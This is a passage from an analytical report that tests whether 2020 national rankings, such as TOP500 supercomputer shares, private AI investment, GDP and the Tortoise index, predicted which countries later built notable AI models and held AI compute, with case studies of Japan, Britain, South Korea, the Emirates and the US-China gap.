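Japan is the clearest example of a single indicator failing. Its supercomputer Fugaku, built by Fujitsu for the research institute RIKEN, took first place on the TOP500 in June 2020 with 415.5 petaflop/s. That was 78% of Japan's total of 530 petaflop/s on the list (TOP500, 2020). Without Fugaku, Japan's share of the list's total performance would have been about 6% instead of 24%. By November, Japan had passed China in total performance, with 593.7 petaflop/s to China's 564.0.

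Fugaku also ranked first in 2020 on the mixed-precision test then called HPL-AI, at 1.42 exaflop/s. HPL-AI is the better of the two tests for this purpose because it is closer to the arithmetic that AI uses, but both measure the speed of one machine, not how many such machines a country's companies will buy. Fugaku runs on general-purpose processors and serves scientists. Pilz and colleagues, who count only systems with AI chips, list the American machine Summit as the leading AI supercomputer of June 2020.

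The investment data were a more accurate warning about Japan, which ranked ninth in 2020. Haag puts Japan's private AI investment from 2013 to 2024 at $6 billion, compared with more than $470 billion in the United States. GDP was as misleading as the TOP500, since Japan ranked third in both.

### Britain, Canada and the DeepMind question

Tortoise ranked Britain third and Canada fourth, and they were third and fifth for private investment. Each had four notable models in 2023 and one in 2025, so their three-year totals look better than their recent record.

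The TOP500 gave a more pessimistic picture of Britain and Canada, which proved a useful warning in this case. Britain's fastest listed machine in June 2020 ranked 32nd and belonged to the Met Office, which forecasts the weather. Canada's fastest ranked 70th. Both countries had respected universities and plenty of startups but little computing power, and after 2020 it became very hard to build a leading model without a lot of it.

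Ranks also did not show how far behind third place was. Haag's totals for 2013 to 2024 are $28 billion for Britain and $15 billion for Canada, about 6% and 3% of the American total. A World Economic Forum article (2020), which drew on Tortoise's index, grouped Britain, Canada, France and Germany as "traditional champions" that would never compete with the two superpowers. That judgment has proved more accurate than the order of the countries within the group.

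The British count depends heavily on one company. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its own AI research group in 2023. The combined laboratory builds Google's Gemini models. Stanford HAI's count by organisation includes DeepMind's work under Google, which had 12 notable models in 2025. Britain had only one notable model that year, so at most one of those 12 can have counted as British.

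If all 12 counted for Britain as well as the United States, Britain would have 12 or 13 models, more than twice South Korea's five, and would rank third in the world. Britain's true contribution is between one and 13 models, but outsiders can't determine it more precisely because Google's Gemini reports credit a company-wide team and don't show who worked in London.

The right figure depends on the question. DeepMind's skilled people are part of Britain's capacity, and they could in principle leave Google and work for someone else in London. But frontier capability concerns what a country's organisations can build, and Google decides what DeepMind works on and where its chips are. A British government that wanted its own model couldn't order one from DeepMind. Tortoise's high rank for Britain therefore reflected the country's talent fairly but was misleading as a forecast of its models.

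### France, South Korea and the Emirates

France produced the third-largest number of notable models from 2023 to 2025, but only the TOP500 had ranked it in the top five. France's place there was mostly luck, because its fastest listed machine in June 2020, PANGEA III, belonged to the oil company Total, which used it to search for oil and gas. Italy's 4% share also depended on an oil company, Eni, and Italy has no notable models in the charts. Mistral, which built several of France's notable models, was founded in 2023, so no 2020 indicator could have included it.

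South Korea went from outside the top five on every ranking in the table to third in the world in 2025. LG AI Research, part of the LG group, built four of the country's five notable models. South Korea is not among the eleven countries in the AI Index's chart of private investment in 2020, partly because a large industrial group can pay for research from its own budget instead of raising money as a startup would. DeepSeek was missing from the Chinese data for the same reason.

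South Korea's third place is also fragile because it rests on only five models. If LG had released one or two fewer, or if Epoch AI had judged them less important, South Korea would have been close to the countries with one model each. Its high rank is not just an accident of counting, though, since Tortoise ranked it fifth for a time and Stanford ranked it seventh for 2023.

The Emirates are an unusual case because the public data from 2020 contained one good clue. Artemis, a supercomputer owned by the Abu Dhabi technology company Group 42, ranked 31st on the June 2020 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, one place above the Met Office's. It used Nvidia's AI chips and reflected a small, wealthy country's decision to spend money on AI. But this one machine supplied only about 0.3% of the list's total performance, so the country's share gave no sign of that decision.

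The country had three notable models in 2023, and Fattorini and colleagues ranked it fifth in the world for that year, helped by large investments and an inflow of skilled people. It had none in the charts for 2024 or 2025. Governments can start such programmes quickly, which makes them hard to predict from past data. They can stop releasing models just as quickly, so a three-year window may include the peak or miss it.

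By contrast, India ranked first in the AI Index's measure of AI skills for 2015 to 2020, with 2.83 times the world average, and fourth in Stanford's ranking for 2023, but it appears in none of the charts of notable models. The skills measure uses data from LinkedIn, which covers only part of the Indian workforce, and LinkedIn users are more likely than non-users to have technical skills. India's large supply of trained engineers is real capacity, but many of them may work for foreign companies.

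### The size of the American lead

The rankings had the top two countries in the right order but were wrong about the gap between them. The table divides the American value by the Chinese value for each measure. The Tortoise ratio is only a rough guide because an index score has no true zero.

| Measure | Date | American value ÷ Chinese value |
|---|---|---|
| TOP500 performance | June 2020 | 1.1 |
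| GDP | 2020 | 1.4 |
| Tortoise score | December 2019 | 1.7 |
| Private AI investment | 2020 | 2.4 |
| AI compute, by location | 2022 to 2026 | About 7 |
| AI compute, by owner, with smuggled chips | End of 2025 | About 9 |

Private investment came closest, but the lead in compute turned out to be about three times as large as the lead in investment. Tortoise also expected China to overtake the United States in five to ten years, between late 2024 and late 2029, if it continued on its path. That period isn't over, but two years into it, China's best models were still months behind, and American companies had several times as much compute. The Allen Institute's forecast, made in the same year, did much better, but it covered only papers.

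The TOP500 was especially misleading about companies. Strohmaier separated the 100 fastest research machines from the 100 fastest commercial ones. In June 2020, China had 52% of the commercial group's total performance and the United States had 16%. Someone who suspected that companies would come to dominate AI and relied on these figures would have predicted a large Chinese lead.

This is because Chinese internet companies had submitted many ordinary clusters, while the big American cloud companies had mostly not submitted theirs. Three of the top 100 machines in June 2020 belonged to an unnamed Chinese company, listed as "Service Provider T". All three used standard processors and ordinary Ethernet, with no AI chips. Such machines can run websites well but are close to useless for training large models.

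Cloud market share was a better clue than the AI rankings. Pilz and colleagues cite market data showing that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 68% of the world cloud market in 2019, close to the 72% to 75% of AI compute now located in the United States. The three companies already had the customers, sites and profits to buy chips on a huge scale once AI became valuable. None of the rankings in the test was designed to measure this, though it is easier to pick the right clue in hindsight.

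The United States may also have led in AI clusters all along. In 2025, Pilz and colleagues used public reports to reconstruct earlier years and found that the United States had about 70% of AI cluster performance at the start of 2019 and China about 20%. The leading American systems in 2019 were government supercomputers such as Summit, but private owners' share of total performance worldwide rose from about 40% that year to about 80% in 2025. Knowing the American share in 2019 would therefore not have been enough to predict who would keep it high.

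China's share then seems to have doubled by 2022, though missing data may explain the rise. If the rise was real, the indicators that showed the two countries nearly level in 2020 were less wrong than they now look, and the gap between them opened later.

### How much weight the test can bear

A test based on twelve countries and a top five is coarse. One more model for Germany, Israel or Britain would have tied that country with South Korea and Canada, and Epoch AI's later additions to its list could easily include one. The difference between a score of 2 and a score of 3 is therefore too small to show that one ranking is better than another, though the scores do show that none of the rankings was clearly better than GDP.

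The choice of outcome also favours some rankings over others, and this one was made with hindsight. Notable models and compute seem the obvious measures in 2026 because large models turned out to matter so much. If the outcome were instead the share of people who use AI, the top four countries would be the Emirates, Singapore, Norway and Ireland, according to Microsoft's estimates. GDP would have identified none of them. The World Economic Forum's article would have done better, since it listed Singapore and Ireland among its "rising stars", a group of smaller countries with strong talent. Microsoft's figures have serious faults, but the example shows that a ranking can fail as a forecast of models and still be useful for something else.

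The biggest difficulty is that AI itself changed. In 2020 about a third of the world's private AI investment, $13.8 billion, went to drug discovery and related medical work, according to the AI Index. Another $4.5 billion went to self-driving vehicles and $4.1 billion to education. In China, the online tutoring company Yuanfudao raised $2.2 billion. If the investment data include the full amount, Yuanfudao accounted for more than a fifth of China's total. In 2021 Beijing banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects.

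Most of the money in the 2020 ranking therefore had little to do with the large language models that now define frontier capability. OpenAI released GPT-3, the first of these models to attract wide attention, in mid-2020. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a month after the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

These changes are a better excuse for missing the size of the American lead than for the errors lower down the rankings. Export controls explain part of the gap between the United States and China, but not why Japan, a close American ally with free access to Nvidia's chips, has no notable models in the charts. They also don't explain the results of Britain and Canada, which had the same access. All three countries lacked companies willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on computing power, and no ranking in the test had an indicator for that.
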